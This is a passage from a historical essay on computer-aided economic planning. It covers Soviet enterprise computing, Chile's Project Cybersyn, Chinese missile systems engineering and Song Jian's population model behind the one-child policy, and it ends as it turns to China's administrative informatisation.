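The Barnaul factory is the most useful case. The designers of its computer system gave workers incentives to enter accurate data, and the factory reportedly raised production by 7 percent through optimal planning, even though it used an old transistor computer. Its troubles came from outside, when the ministry cut its requests, which suggests that poor machines were not the decisive obstacle. But Barnaul was a showcase, and Soviet claims of savings from computers were often unreliable.

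A better test would compare factories with the same computers but different bonus rules, or with the same rules but better computers. East Germany comes close to the second comparison. One computer centre there served 236 organisations with seven machines, while early Soviet centres of the same type served about 30 organisations on average. Better equipment evidently helped a centre serve more customers. To separate the explanations, one would need to know whether those customers used the computers to optimise production or only to do their accounts.

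### Gorbachev and the microcomputer

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in 1985, first tried to fix the supply of machines. The plan for 1986–90 called for 1.1 million personal computers. A new research complex was supposed to coordinate their development, but in July 1986 it occupied 17 buildings scattered across Moscow, and four ministries were already making their own models.

Personal computers also raised a problem of control. A mainframe in a central office processed the figures a factory sent in and returned fixed reports. A bookkeeper with a personal computer could run her own calculations and try out several versions of a plan. This might finally get managers to use computers for more than accounts, but it would also help them hide stocks and spare capacity better than they could in a handwritten ledger. The study considered such concealment a bigger worry for the Politburo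 than bookkeepers circulating banned literature on their computers, since many office computers stood in public places and did little besides accounts.

One answer was to supply specialised bookkeeping machines and impose standard software on them. But directors who expected inspectors to read everything would have the same reasons as before to avoid serious analysis. The other answer was to give enterprises more independence and collect less information about them. Gorbachev's government tried this as well, and ordered that the statistics enterprises had to supply be cut by half. Since 1975, collection had grown by 70 percent in one five-year period and 60 percent in the next, so halving it would still have left it about a third above the 1975 level.

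Meanwhile, the ministries kept building systems to gather more data. The Minsk Tractor Plant, whose computer system had been famous for years, was supplying five times as much data as the statistical agency had approved.

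## Chile's Project Cybersyn, 1971 to 1973

In 1971 Chile gave Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management, the chance to try out his idea that a government should ask for very few figures. Soviet ministries, by contrast, responded to bad figures by asking for more.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, invited Beer to Chile. Flores held the third-highest post in the State Development Corporation (CORFO), which ran the nationalised industries. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012), the main history of the project, recounts that Flores wrote to Beer in July 1971 that he could now apply scientific management "on a national scale". Beer replied that he would give up any of his existing contracts for the work, and he arrived that November.

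CORFO had grown quickly. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. Real wages in the factories had risen by an average of 30 percent, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an article drawn from the book. The factories had to meet the extra demand or prices would climb. Meanwhile, the United States was cutting Chile's access to credit, which made imported parts harder to buy. CORFO's managers needed to know early which factories were in trouble, but their reports were long printed documents based on monthly or yearly data.

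### Requisite variety and the viable system model

Beer began from Ashby's law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of different states that something can be in. Suppose a textile mill can suffer 12 kinds of trouble, such as late cotton, broken looms or a shortage of dye, and a distant ministry has only three standing instructions. Suppose also that no instruction has the same result for two different troubles. Each instruction can then restore normal output for at most one kind of trouble, so the ministry can put right at most three of the 12. In general:

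number of different results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With 12 disturbances and three responses, the mill will end up in at least four different conditions, and only one of them is normal.

The problem grows quickly as mills are added. Three such mills, each either running normally or having one of the 12 troubles, have 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combined states. A centre that managed all three in detail would need suitable orders for every combination, while each mill's staff have only 12 troubles to learn.

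*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* explains that Beer defined control as self-regulation, the ability of a system to adapt to changes and survive. He concluded that a government could not control an economy by dominating it. He thought the centre should treat a factory as a black box, monitoring its inputs and outputs and letting the people inside correct most problems themselves.

He turned this into a design called the viable system model, based on the human nervous system, which keeps the heart beating without any conscious decision. The model has five levels. Raúl Espejo, the Chilean engineer who directed the project, uses the names below in *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (Espejo 2015). The mill is an invented example.

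| Level | Function | In a textile mill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Policy | The board decides what the mill is for, such as cheap cotton cloth |
| 4 | Intelligence | Staff study future demand and new fibres |
| 3 | Cohesion | The manager moves workers and electricity between shops |
| 2 | Coordination | A shared schedule stops the spinners making more yarn than the weavers can use |
| 1 | Implementation | The spinning, weaving and dyeing shops do the work and fix their own troubles |

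The bottom three levels run the mill from day to day and send up only the most important information, so that people at the top two can think about the future. Beer applied the same five levels at every scale. The mill is a working unit at level one of the textile sector, which is in turn a working unit at level one of national industry.

Beer explained the model to Allende on 12 November 1971. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. When Beer reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." He also asked for a system that would be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". Both remarks come from Beer's memory, though the interpreter, Roberto Cañete, later confirmed his account.

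### The four parts

The team called the project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". Chile's national computer corporation could spare time on only one of its four mainframes, so Beer built the network around that one. He used telex machines, which send typed text to one another over telephone lines or radio links. The state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage that an earlier government had bought and never installed. The team used these to connect factories to CORFO without spending scarce foreign currency.

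The computer ran a program called Cyberstride, which checked daily figures from the factories for unusual changes. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version in London while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. The temporary version produced its first results in mid-March 1972, about four months after Beer arrived.

A separate team worked on CHECO, a simulation of the Chilean economy. Ministers were supposed to use it to test a policy before adopting it.

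The operations room became the best-known part of the project. It was hexagonal, with fibreglass chairs, and a visitor could change the screens by pressing buttons on an armrest. The screens looked like computer displays, but slide projectors behind the wall produced the images, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. Allende visited on 30 December 1972, sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button.

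By January 1973 the team had working prototypes of everything except the simulator.

### One figure on its way from the mill

Before a mill could join, engineers had to visit it, choose which quantities to measure and decide what range was normal for each. Suppose they choose the daily output of cloth, set the usual level at 100, and find that it varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3. One Monday the mill makes only 88.

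Clerks sent figures by telex to CORFO, where staff ran them through the mainframe. The Cyberstride program then assessed whether a change was a passing anomaly, a lasting step up or down, or the start of a steady or accelerating trend. According to Cosma Shalizi, whose *Project Cybersyn* (2022) examines Medina's book and the technical papers from the 1970s, the program used a statistical method that P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens published in 1971. The method gives each explanation a probability and revises the probabilities as new figures arrive.

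Monday's figure of 88 fits a passing anomaly and a lasting drop equally well, but suppose that anomalies have been ten times as common in the past. On Tuesday the mill makes 89. That is close to what one would expect after a lasting drop, but very unlikely if Monday was an anomaly, because output should then have returned to about 100. With daily variation of this size, Tuesday's figure is nearly 800 times as likely under a lasting drop. The odds therefore move from 10 to 1 in favour of an anomaly to almost 80 to 1 in favour of a lasting drop, and the program raises an alarm.

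In Beer's design, the alarm went back to the mill, whose staff had some time to fix the problem themselves. If the dye had run out and the manager could borrow some from a neighbour, nobody above him needed to hear about it. If the time passed and output was still low, the alarm went up to the committee for the textile sector, and could go higher from there. Beer called this an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The delay protected the mill's independence because the centre learned only of problems the mill could not fix.

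Archived telexes show that in practice, when Cyberstride found a figure outside its range, a member of the computer corporation told the factory, the CORFO telex room and Espejo's office at the same time. The delay therefore depended on CORFO's staff keeping a promise to hold back, since they could easily get the warning from their own telex room.

Figures also took so long to travel from the mill through the mainframe and back that Shalizi calls Cyberstride "a complete flop" as a way of catching problems early. In the invented mill, the alarm depends on Tuesday's figure, and if the result comes back a week or two later, the manager will already have noticed that he has no dye.

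Because alarms came late, managers had little reason to send their figures promptly, which delayed the alarms further. Espejo could not order the state factories to take part, and many managers were too busy keeping production going to participate.

There is also no sign that a minister consulted CHECO. In any case, its models would have been hard to connect to the daily telexed figures.

### The October strike

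In October 1972 forty thousand truck owners, with financial support from the United States, stopped work to protest against the government. They refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials, and they blocked roads, sometimes violently. Shopkeepers' and business associations joined them.

Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people, including the cabinet, the leaders of the coalition parties and trade union representatives. Other centres handled areas such as transport, energy, banking and food. Telex machines, many already installed for Cybersyn, linked the centres, and Flores added a secret telephone network with 84 numbers. The telex room at CORFO, which held twenty machines, became the centre for industry. Beer called the noise there "indescribable" and estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

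Most of the messages were simple. A factory reported that it was running out of fuel, and the centre looked for another factory that could spare some. A manager needed a truck to fetch his raw materials from Valparaíso. Officials also used the network to track which roads were open. Unlike telephone calls, telexes left a written record, so people could later see where a decision had gone wrong.

The strike ended on 2 November through a political bargain in which Allende brought senior generals into his cabinet. General Carlos Prats, who accompanied him to the operations room that December, was by then minister of the interior. Some later accounts credit the network with breaking the strike, which overstates its role. People who worked on the network and people who only used it agreed that it had helped the government survive, and Medina accepts their view. These witnesses were all on the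 government's side, but their claim is plausible. Shalizi judges that the telexes gave the government more time and a stronger bargaining position, which seems about right.

None of this involved Cyberstride, CHECO or the operations room. Officials read the messages and decided what to do, and Shalizi remarks that telegrams would have served as well. People did the work by typewriter, so the usual admiring story that cybernetics saved Allende from the truckers wrongly credits the computer.

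Managers also had more to gain from the messages they sent during the strike than from the daily indicators. A manager who telexed CORFO that he had no fuel might get some the same day, so he might ask for too much but was unlikely to hide the shortage. Reporting his daily output brought him no benefit and could prompt awkward questions. Soviet directors falsified such figures for years. Shalizi notes that Medina never mentions this problem, and infers that it might not have occurred to anyone. He adds that it would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important.

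A second truck strike in August 1973 showed that information alone could do little. The government again used the telexes to find open roads and available trucks, but it could not stop its opponents from attacking the trucks, buses and trains still running, and by the middle of the month twenty people had died.

### Workers, engineers and the press

Allende had asked for worker participation, but it is hard to find much of it in the system the team built. Engineers chose each factory's indicators by timing and measuring its operations. The technique came from Taylorism, an American school of management that broke work into timed steps and moved decisions from workers to managers. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* suggests that the engineers may have built this relationship between workers and managers into their models without meaning to.

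Beer saw the difficulty, at least after the October strike, when workers across the country kept factories open and set up their own ways of distributing goods. He now argued that workers should control Cybersyn and design the models of their own plants, because nobody knew a plant better than a man who had spent his life in it. He also planned Cyberfolk, in which citizens would turn a dial to show the government how satisfied they were. The team made a handful of prototype dials.

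Medina doubts that Beer's proposals would have worked even with more time. The workers would have needed representatives, and she cites research on Allende's factories by Juan Espinosa and Andrew Zimbalist, who found that such representatives tend to become a new group of privileged administrators. Shalizi calls Beer's talk of participation "just talk". But Cybersyn did not threaten anyone's job, because the government wanted to raise employment and the system automated no labour.

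The press made the opposite complaint, that the system was too powerful. On 7 January 1973 the *Observer* in London ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and claimed that the government had secretly started using a computer to control the whole economy. A Chilean opposition magazine, *Qué Pasa*, wrote that the governing coalition "Controls Us by Computer", and added that the computers did not seem to have studied inflation or the long queues. Medina calls the *Observer* article damaging and untrue, and it was far-fetched given what Cyberstride could do at the time.

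Yet members of the project had a similar worry. Espejo and Flores were among those who read a draft of Beer's February speech, and Espejo telexed back that Beer had treated the revolution as a problem of control and left out power. If cybernetics ignored power, he wrote, it "might be used for social repression". Beer answered that he could not write his next book in one lecture. He conceded that an alarm sent over a manager's head reduced the factory's freedom, but argued that this was necessary for the whole economy to survive. On 1 March he complained to Espejo that he was in a "false position", with critics in Britain and the United States accusing him while Brazil and South Africa, both under repressive governments, invited him to build them something similar.

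Medina agrees more with the critics than with Beer. She thinks Cybersyn might have supported democracy and participation if the team had built it as Beer imagined. But his safeguards lay mostly in how people had agreed to use the system, and another government could have kept the machines and dropped the agreements. She concludes that the same technology could have served many forms of government, including a totalitarian one. The alarm that reached everybody at once is good evidence for her conclusion, because that safeguard was lost even under a government that wanted it.

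Admirers tend to describe the system that Beer hoped for. An article in Red Pepper, a British left-wing magazine, describes a "nervous system" that was to connect workers, communities and the government. Eaton (2018), in the New Statesman's *Project Cybersyn*, calls it "Chile's socialist internet", although an internet connects computers and Cybersyn had only one. Gómez-Venegas (2019), in *Cybersyn y la memoria simbólica del papel*, thinks that scholars have paid too much attention to photographs of the operations room, and instead examines the telex network and the processing of data. Shalizi also suspects that much of the project's following comes from the photographs. He thinks a finished Cybersyn would have been an early "dashboard", a display that tracks a set of indicators and warns when one of them changes. Such a display can be quite useful, but people still have to solve the problems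 it detects, such as a shortage of dye.

### What the lack of a ruling party changed

Chile is a poor test of whether computers can plan an economy, because Cybersyn did not calculate a plan. Its Cyberstride software reported when a factory was making less than usual, whereas Kantorovich's method is used to calculate what a factory should make. The project also had less than two years, in a country with runaway inflation, falling copper prices and almost no foreign credit. Better equipment might have shortened the delays, and managers might then have taken the reports seriously or started to lie, but the coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out.

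Within a year, CORFO had linked factories across a country more than 5,000 kilometres long. Soviet agencies argued for most of a decade over OGAS, Glushkov's far more centralised network, and never built it. Medina points out that Chile was much smaller and that its system sent only limited information up to the government. It probably also helped that CORFO ran most of the nationalised sector, so it did not have to ask a rival agency for data, as Gosplan would have had to ask the statisticians.

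The lack of a Leninist party made Cybersyn easier to start. Soviet mathematicians had needed years, and a reading of Marx that favored cybernetics, before they could defend Wiener in print. In Chile, Flores wrote Beer a letter, and four months later Beer was explaining the model to the president. No Chilean party had the power to rule on whether cybernetics was good Marxism, and a coalition that had promised to respect the constitution had reason to like a theory of control that left room for autonomy. New Socialist, another sympathetic left-wing publication, says Flores wanted to avoid the cumbersome, top-down Soviet model.

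It also meant that opponents could attack the project in public, and that Espejo had no party committee behind him when a factory manager ignored his requests. Soviet officials had more power over managers, but that power produced obedient paperwork more often than accurate figures. Managers in both countries avoided computers that did little for them, so one-party rule cannot fully explain why Soviet managers did. It is harder to say whether one-party rule made the problem worse, because Chilean managers had no Soviet-style bonuses that depended on the figures they sent to Cyberstride.

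While imprisoned on Dawson Island, in the far south, after the coup, Flores explained the government's failure to his fellow prisoners in cybernetic terms. He argued that the government had disrupted the market, which had been regulating the economy, faster than it could build a replacement, so variety grew but the means of controlling it did not. Sergio Bitar, Allende's former minister of mining, later adopted this explanation in a history of the period. Flores himself came to find it insufficient. "My problem was not variety," he said of his time in the cabinet, explaining that his problem had been persuading other people.

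The new military rulers faced no elections or opposition newspapers, and they had inherited what *Qué Pasa* had described as a machine for controlling Chileans. They questioned members of the team, and one soldier stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife, but the rulers then lost interest in the system. By 1975 they had decided to sell most of the nationalised firms, and they had little use for a system for monitoring state factories.

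## Systems engineering in China, from missiles to the one-child policy

Unlike Glushkov and Beer, Chinese missile engineers had an organisation that already worked and a government willing to give it almost anything it needed. They had learned to manage the building of one very difficult machine at a time. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, they offered to apply the same methods to the rest of the country. The biggest test of those methods was population policy, where a missile scientist's computer model helped to justify limiting most couples to one child.

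### Qian Xuesen and the overall design department

By his late thirties Qian was one of the leading rocket scientists in the United States. In June 1950 federal agents told him his name was on an old list of Communist Party members, and the military revoked his security clearance. He denied the charge and tried to leave for China. According to ChinaFile, he then spent two weeks in a cell and several years under surveillance. He took up cybernetics because he was shut out of classified work, and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954).

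Qian Xuesen's *Engineering Cybernetics* is about keeping machines stable and does not discuss Wiener's worries about society. Caltech, Qian's employer at the time, lists the control of systems with many variables among the book's subjects. In an engine, for example, opening the fuel valve raises both the speed and the temperature, so an operator who corrects the speed also disturbs the temperature. An engineer can link the controls so that each adjustment changes only the speed or only the temperature.

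The US government let Qian leave in 1955, reportedly in exchange for 11 captured American airmen. Wang Hongzhe recounts that on the ship home, Qian and the mathematician Xu Guozhi discussed combining operations research with a planned economy. Qian thought these methods had greatly improved American military logistics during the war, and that a socialist country could develop them further. The two men set up China's first operations research group in 1956, but the Chinese government mainly wanted Qian to work on missiles.

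Teams working on different parts of a missile can easily undermine one another's work. For example, the guidance team might add 40 kilograms of instruments to improve accuracy. The extra weight shortens the range, so the engine team adds thrust. More thrust causes more vibration, which disturbs the new instruments and leaves the missile worse, even though each team did its own job well.

China's missile academy handled such conflicts through an overall design department. The department set requirements for the whole missile, such as range and weight, and divided these into targets for the teams that designed the parts. When two teams' targets clashed, it worked out which choice was better for the missile and told both teams to follow it.

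In March 1962 the first missile that Chinese engineers had designed themselves crashed soon after launch. They had treated the missile's body as rigid, but it bent slightly in flight, and the bending disturbed the control system. The crash showed why the academy needed the department, because the people who built the body and the people who built the controls could each have checked their own work and found nothing wrong. The academy strengthened the department's authority, and a redesigned missile flew successfully in June 1964.

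Missiles suited this kind of management because everybody agreed on the goal, which came from outside the department, and everybody could see whether the missile had reached its target. Failure was therefore much harder to hide than in a Soviet factory, where a director could report output that he had not produced.

The programme also had first claim on scarce materials and skilled people. Erickson (2014) describes China as the first developing nation to achieve some production capability across all of aerospace, despite limited resources and access to technology. A poor country can do this by diverting resources from other sectors, but the advantage could not extend to the whole economy because not every sector can have first claim.

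### Missile scientists and neighbourhood factories

Military work also protected cybernetics during the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval that Mao launched in 1966. In 1962, Qian had recruited Song Jian, who had just returned from studying cybernetics in Moscow, to help set up China's first cybernetics laboratory. Wenxuecity (2024) reports that when the Cultural Revolution began, military officials sent Song to a rocket launch site in the Gobi desert to keep him out of it. According to Law & Liberty, he and his associates could get whatever resources they needed.

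This protection had limits. In 1968, members of a political faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in missile materials. Still, the missile programme kept most of its people and equipment, while universities stopped normal teaching and many social scientists went to work on farms.

Over the same years, Mao's followers ran an electronics campaign on nearly opposite principles. In 1956 Mao had criticised the Soviet Union for concentrating everything in the hands of the central authorities. His aide Chen Boda wanted electronics to lead the whole economy, and the campaign's supporters rejected the idea that only large enterprises could make electronics. Neighbourhood workshops and textile mills began producing components and even computers. A door-handle factory became the Yangtze River Radio Factory and switched to making computers.

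The campaign grew quickly. By 1968, according to Wang, local electronics industries were producing 825 million yuan of goods a year, compared with 494 million from central enterprises. In 1970 the country had two and a half times as many electronics factories as in 1969, and about twenty times as many as in 1965. The campaign was partly meant to ensure that if Soviet troops took Beijing and the north, the interior provinces could still make radios and other equipment for a guerrilla war.

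Wang admires the campaign, and his figures show that it spread electronics to places with no experience of it, including Tibet. But the figures measure money and factories, which are little evidence of how well the products worked. American computer specialists who toured some of the plants in 1972 praised their good order in a 1973 report, but their hosts had arranged the visits. After Mao's death, the new leaders turned to the missile engineers for advice.

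In September 1978 Qian, Xu and Qian's colleague Wang Shouyun set out a civilian programme in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*. They explained how the overall design department worked and argued that its method, systems engineering, could help organise any complex undertaking, including factories and whole branches of the economy. The article was less clear about who would choose the goal. The department had never had to decide the purpose of a missile, but an economy has many purposes, and people disagree about them.

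### Song Jian's population model

A chance meeting led Song to work on population. In 1975 he visited the University of Twente in the Netherlands and met Geert Jan Olsder, a mathematician who was applying control theory to birth rates. Olsder's work drew on warnings that the world was running out of resources, the best known of which was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome. The two met again in Finland in 1978. According to Kanebridge News, Olsder later told a journalist that he felt like one domino in a long row.

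Song's model follows each age group through time. People aged 20 this year become people aged 21 next year, minus those who die. New babies enter at the bottom:

births in a year = β × (women aged 15 × *h*₁₅ + women aged 16 × *h*₁₆ + … + women aged 49 × *h*₄₉)

Here β is the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have in her lifetime at current rates. Each *h* is the share of those children she has at the corresponding age. An engineer who treats β as the control can ask what value would bring the population to a chosen size, much as he would ask what thrust would bring a rocket to a chosen height. *Population System Control*, a later book by Song and Yu Jingyuan, developed this into a theory of optimal control.

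A much simpler version, with three age groups and 25-year steps, shows how the model behaves. It starts with 980 million people, the official figure for 1979, of whom 500 million are under 25, 300 million are aged 25 to 49, and 180 million are 50 or older. In each step, 90% of the youngest group survive into the middle group, 80% of the middle group survive into the oldest, and everyone in the oldest group dies. The age split and survival rates are invented.

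After 25 years the middle group has 500 × 0.9 = 450 million people, and the oldest has 300 × 0.8 = 240 million. Half of the middle group are women, so if each has two children the new youngest group is also 450 million. The total is 1,140 million. The next step gives these results, in millions:

| Children per woman | Under 25 | 25 to 49 | 50 and over | Total after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
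| 3 | 911 | 608 | 360 | 1,879 |
| 2 | 405 | 405 | 360 | 1,170 |
| 1 | 101 | 203 | 360 | 664 |

Even with two children per woman, which is too few to replace the parents in this example, the population is larger after 50 years than at the start because the large young generation has grown up and had children of its own. Demographers call this momentum. Keyfitz (1982), in *Population and Employment in China*, calculated that if China's actual fertility had fallen to replacement level in 1980, the population would still have reached 1,222 million in 2000 and passed 1.5 billion by 2075.

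The oldest group is the same size in every row because all its members were alive at the start. With one child per woman, there are only 203 million people aged 25 to 49 for the 360 million in the oldest group, which a planner who looked only at the last column would miss.

Starting in late 1979, Song gave officials reports based on his model. He calculated that China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. His group also held that the ideal population for about that date was 700 million or less, and that China could reach it only if women had closer to one child each than two.

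The arithmetic was sound, but the three-child scenario was already out of date. Gu and Cai (2011) give a fertility rate of 2.72 for 1978, down from 5.81 in 1970. Holding fertility at three for a century therefore assumed that a steep fall would partly reverse and then stop. The target of 700 million was weaker still, because an ideal population can't be calculated from births and deaths alone. It also depends on assumptions about food, water and future technology, and Song's group took theirs from the Western warnings about limits, which critics have since largely discredited.

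### How the missile scientists won the argument

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has written the fullest account of how this model reached the leadership. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that Song used the resources of defence science, and the self-confidence of an elite scientist, to redefine the population problem and persuade leaders that one child for nearly everyone was the only solution. The publisher's summary of her book *Just One Child* makes the stronger claim that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking.

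Song had several advantages over the social scientists. He had computers and Qian's support. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010) credits that support with helping him into an influential post. His listeners had just been through a decade in which political slogans outranked expertise. Many were eager to defer to science, and a projection to 2080 with exact figures must have looked nothing like a slogan to them.

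Song's calculations relied on poor data. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that China had no reliable population data at the time. The country had not held a census since 1964, and Keyfitz was still calling every estimate provisional in early 1982. Greenhalgh also said that Song "treated people like missiles". Song's plan prevailed over the objections of Liang Zhongtang, who argued at key meetings that rural families found the idea of a single child unthinkable. These families relied on their children for labour and for support in old age, which Song's equations left out.

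In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, Greenhalgh (2003) rejects the American view that the policy was simply what a repressive communist regime would do, and argues that its central ideas came from Western science. She also credits Song's intervention with helping to break a political deadlock over population control.

Her account suggests that Leninist doctrine may not protect a party from foreign theories. The Chinese party adopted a fashionable Western forecast within a few years, with little of the philosophical argument that had delayed Soviet cybernetics. Song's standing as a military scientist seems to have discouraged needed criticism of the forecast.

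### What had happened before 1980

Other scholars doubt that the model mattered so much. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, point out that party leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's reports, and think that Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth control, played a critical part in pushing for it, probably with strong support from Hua Guofeng and Deng Xiaoping. The record of how the leaders decided is still unclear. On this reading, Song gave politicians who wanted faster growth in income per person a scientific reason for what they already meant to do.

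The two accounts overlap, since Whyte and colleagues rely on Greenhalgh's research and agree that Song came to dominate the experts' debate. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* notes that several provinces also began restricting couples to one child in late 1979, and this timing supports Whyte and colleagues' view of the politicians. Song probably had more influence on how strict the rule was and on the defeat of milder proposals than on the decision to tighten birth control.

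The state's power to enforce such a rule came from earlier birth planning rather than from cybernetics. In 1957 Mao had complained that factories had plans for cloth and steel but that "there is no plan for producing humans". From the early 1970s officials ran a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which required late marriage, at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local staff kept records of women's contraception and menstrual cycles. Some factories had quotas for births as well as for goods, and women who became pregnant without permission faced heavy pressure to have an abortion.

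Fertility roughly halved during that campaign. Whyte and colleagues estimate that at least 70 percent of the fall since 1970 came before the one-child policy began. The fertility rate dropped in 1980, rose again, then fluctuated for most of the decade, even though the state carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations in 1983 alone.

Part of that rise came from the Marriage Law of 1980, which made it easier for couples to marry younger than the 1970s campaign had allowed. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, and earlier marriage accounted for at least 16 percent of the increase in fertility in 1981. An overall design department is supposed to catch cases where one team's change undoes another's, but apparently nobody was doing that job for population policy.

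To estimate the policy's effect, Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, built a "synthetic China", a statistical stand-in for the country without its birth policies. They found that the 1970s campaign had a large effect and the one-child policy a much smaller one. If China had kept the milder 1970s rules and developed normally, its fertility and population would have followed a very similar path.

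A *Formal comment* on that study fairly objects that its comparison changes in 1979 to one that starts from China's already reduced fertility. Chinese birth rates stayed well below those of 16 countries that had started from similar levels in 1970, and the two-child programme, the one-child rule, or both could have caused the remaining gap. But the gap doesn't show that China needed the one-child rule, because continuing the two-child programme might have produced much of it.

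The party's own goal for 2000 suggests the same thing. It was to keep the population within 1.2 billion, according to an official text reprinted by Beijing Review (2011). Keyfitz's projection, which assumed immediate replacement fertility, was only 22 million higher. About 1.1 million fewer births a year, out of roughly 16 million, would have closed the difference. Demographers proposed allowing two children per couple with longer gaps between births, which might have come close to the goal.

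### Thirty-five years to a correction

The leadership announced the one-child policy nationally on 25 September 1980, in an open letter to members of the party and its youth league. Officials reassured the public that they could change course if births fell too far. Tian Xueyuan drafted a report on the policy for the party's Secretariat that year. He writes that the report covered possible problems and countermeasures, and described the policy as a measure for one generation, or 25 to 30 years at most.

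The one-child policy was soon partly corrected. Rural families resisted it, and after the sterilisation drive of 1983 most of the countryside moved to a compromise that allowed a second child if the first was a girl. Village officials could not avoid noticing this resistance, but nobody could observe the policy's slower effects as directly.

Fertility fell below replacement level around 1990, but the leadership waited until November 2013 to announce a partial relaxation for couples not already exempt. All couples could have two children from 1 January 2016, and three from 2021. Wang, Gu and Cai judge in *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (2016) that the change came at least a decade late, and they blame some academics as well as politicians.

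An engineer learns within minutes that a missile has failed and can build another, but a baby not born in 1985 leaves a gap in the workforce about twenty years later and in the care of the elderly several decades after that. This delay would be a problem for any government, and it makes regular outside criticism more valuable. Keyfitz warned in 1982 that one-child families would produce a "very awkward age distribution" when people born in the 1960s claimed support in old age, around 2040. Chinese officials therefore had the warning in time, but no procedure required them to act on it.

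The party's system for managing officials made matters worse. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed his birth target could lose a promotion or his post, however well he did on everything else. The rule got better results than Soviet planners achieved, but it also gave officials a reason to hide births, and demographers have had to allow for under-reporting. A planner who saw a very low birth rate could then attribute it to unreported births and keep the one-child policy.

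In the late 1990s the birth-planning commission also sponsored a study to measure its own success. The study fitted a straight line to the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it forwards, and counted the gap between the line and the actual birth rates as births prevented. This gave 338 million for 1970 to 1998. For 1998 the line gave 28.4 births per thousand people, while the 16 similar countries averaged 22.0. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with births prevented in the 1970s.

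Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang made a related criticism in *Population, Policy, and Politics*. They questioned the claim that the policy had prevented 400 million births and asked why it had lasted longer than its creators planned. The family-planning agency had staff in every village and a strong interest in keeping the policy. Parents who had lost a pregnancy because of it could not vote against it and had little chance of publishing an objection.

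Officials had been able to push β down, but births did not recover when the leaders reversed the policy and raised the limit. Guo and Yi (2026) attribute today's low fertility less to quotas than to the cost of raising children, unequal expectations of women and a lasting preference for one-child families. China's population fell for a fourth consecutive year in 2025. Song had projected that it would exceed 3 billion by 2050 if women had three children each.

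### Qian's open complex giant systems

By 1990 Qian no longer thought that mathematics alone could steer a society. In an article with Yu Jingyuan, Song's co-author on population, and the computer scientist Dai Ruwei, he called societies "open complex giant systems", meaning systems with a vast number of parts of many kinds that interact with one another and with the outside world. Engineers could predict a rocket's behavior from its equations, but he wrote that for a society "Not even a supercomputer is up to the task", and he expected future computers to fail too.

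He proposed a method called metasynthesis, which combines experts' judgement with data and computer models. One example came from the early 1980s, when the state paid farmers more for grain than it charged shoppers in the cities, and the subsidy was straining the budget. Economists suggested how prices, wages and subsidies affected one another. Engineers turned these relationships into equations and used a computer to simulate different policies. The economists then criticised the results, and the engineers revised the model until the group found it credible.

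This was better than Song's procedure, because people who knew the subject could object before the government acted. But the process ended when the experts were satisfied, which is a much easier test to pass than a missile launch. The shoppers and farmers were included only as data, and Qian showed little interest in hearing from them more directly. After the army crushed the protests of June 1989, he publicly denounced the pro-democracy movement, and ChinaFile reports that he called an astrophysicist who had encouraged the students the "scum of the nation".

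The party gave Qian Xuesen its highest honour for a scientist in 1991, and the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, began to teach his ideas. But the leadership never created the overall design department he wanted for the whole country. It would have set requirements for every ministry and settled disputes between them, which the Politburo regards as its own job.

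## AI as a tool of planning and administration in China

The Politburo never gave Qian his national design department. But from the 1990s the government built much of what such a department would have needed, starting with networks and databases and later adding AI models to analyse the data. Chinese officials call this spread of computers and data through the economy and the state informatisation. China now has far better machines and telephone lines than the Soviet Union had, so it is a fairer test of whether officials in a party-state will use computers honestly.

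### From golden projects to neighbourhood grids

China was late to adopt computers. In 1985 it had one for every 20 in the United States, according to Knight's *Trust is good, control is better* (2025), a study of the social credit system. The country's first private computer company was founded in 1984, and its first clients were ministries and large state firms, according to Bequelin's *Shooting the Suns* (2026). Around that time Xi Jinping, then party secretary of a rural county, reportedly called for a "cobweb-shaped" information network to serve as the party's eyes and ears.

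In the mid-1990s the government launched three "golden projects". Golden Bridge built connections between departments and regions, Golden Customs computerised trade paperwork, and Golden Card promoted bank cards and electronic payments. By 2002 there were 12 such projects. Golden Shield, the police project, began in 1998 and by 2006 connected 90 percent of local police organisations.

It probably helped that most of the projects covered one function, such as tax or water. Glushkov had asked rival Soviet agencies to share a network, but a Chinese tax office could buy computers without sharing its records with other agencies. Golden Bridge is missing from the later list of 12, though this may only be because engineers had already laid the cables. Data sharing has certainly remained difficult. EUCLERA's English translation of the current national plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*,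 shows planners still promising more sharing of government data across departments, levels and regions.

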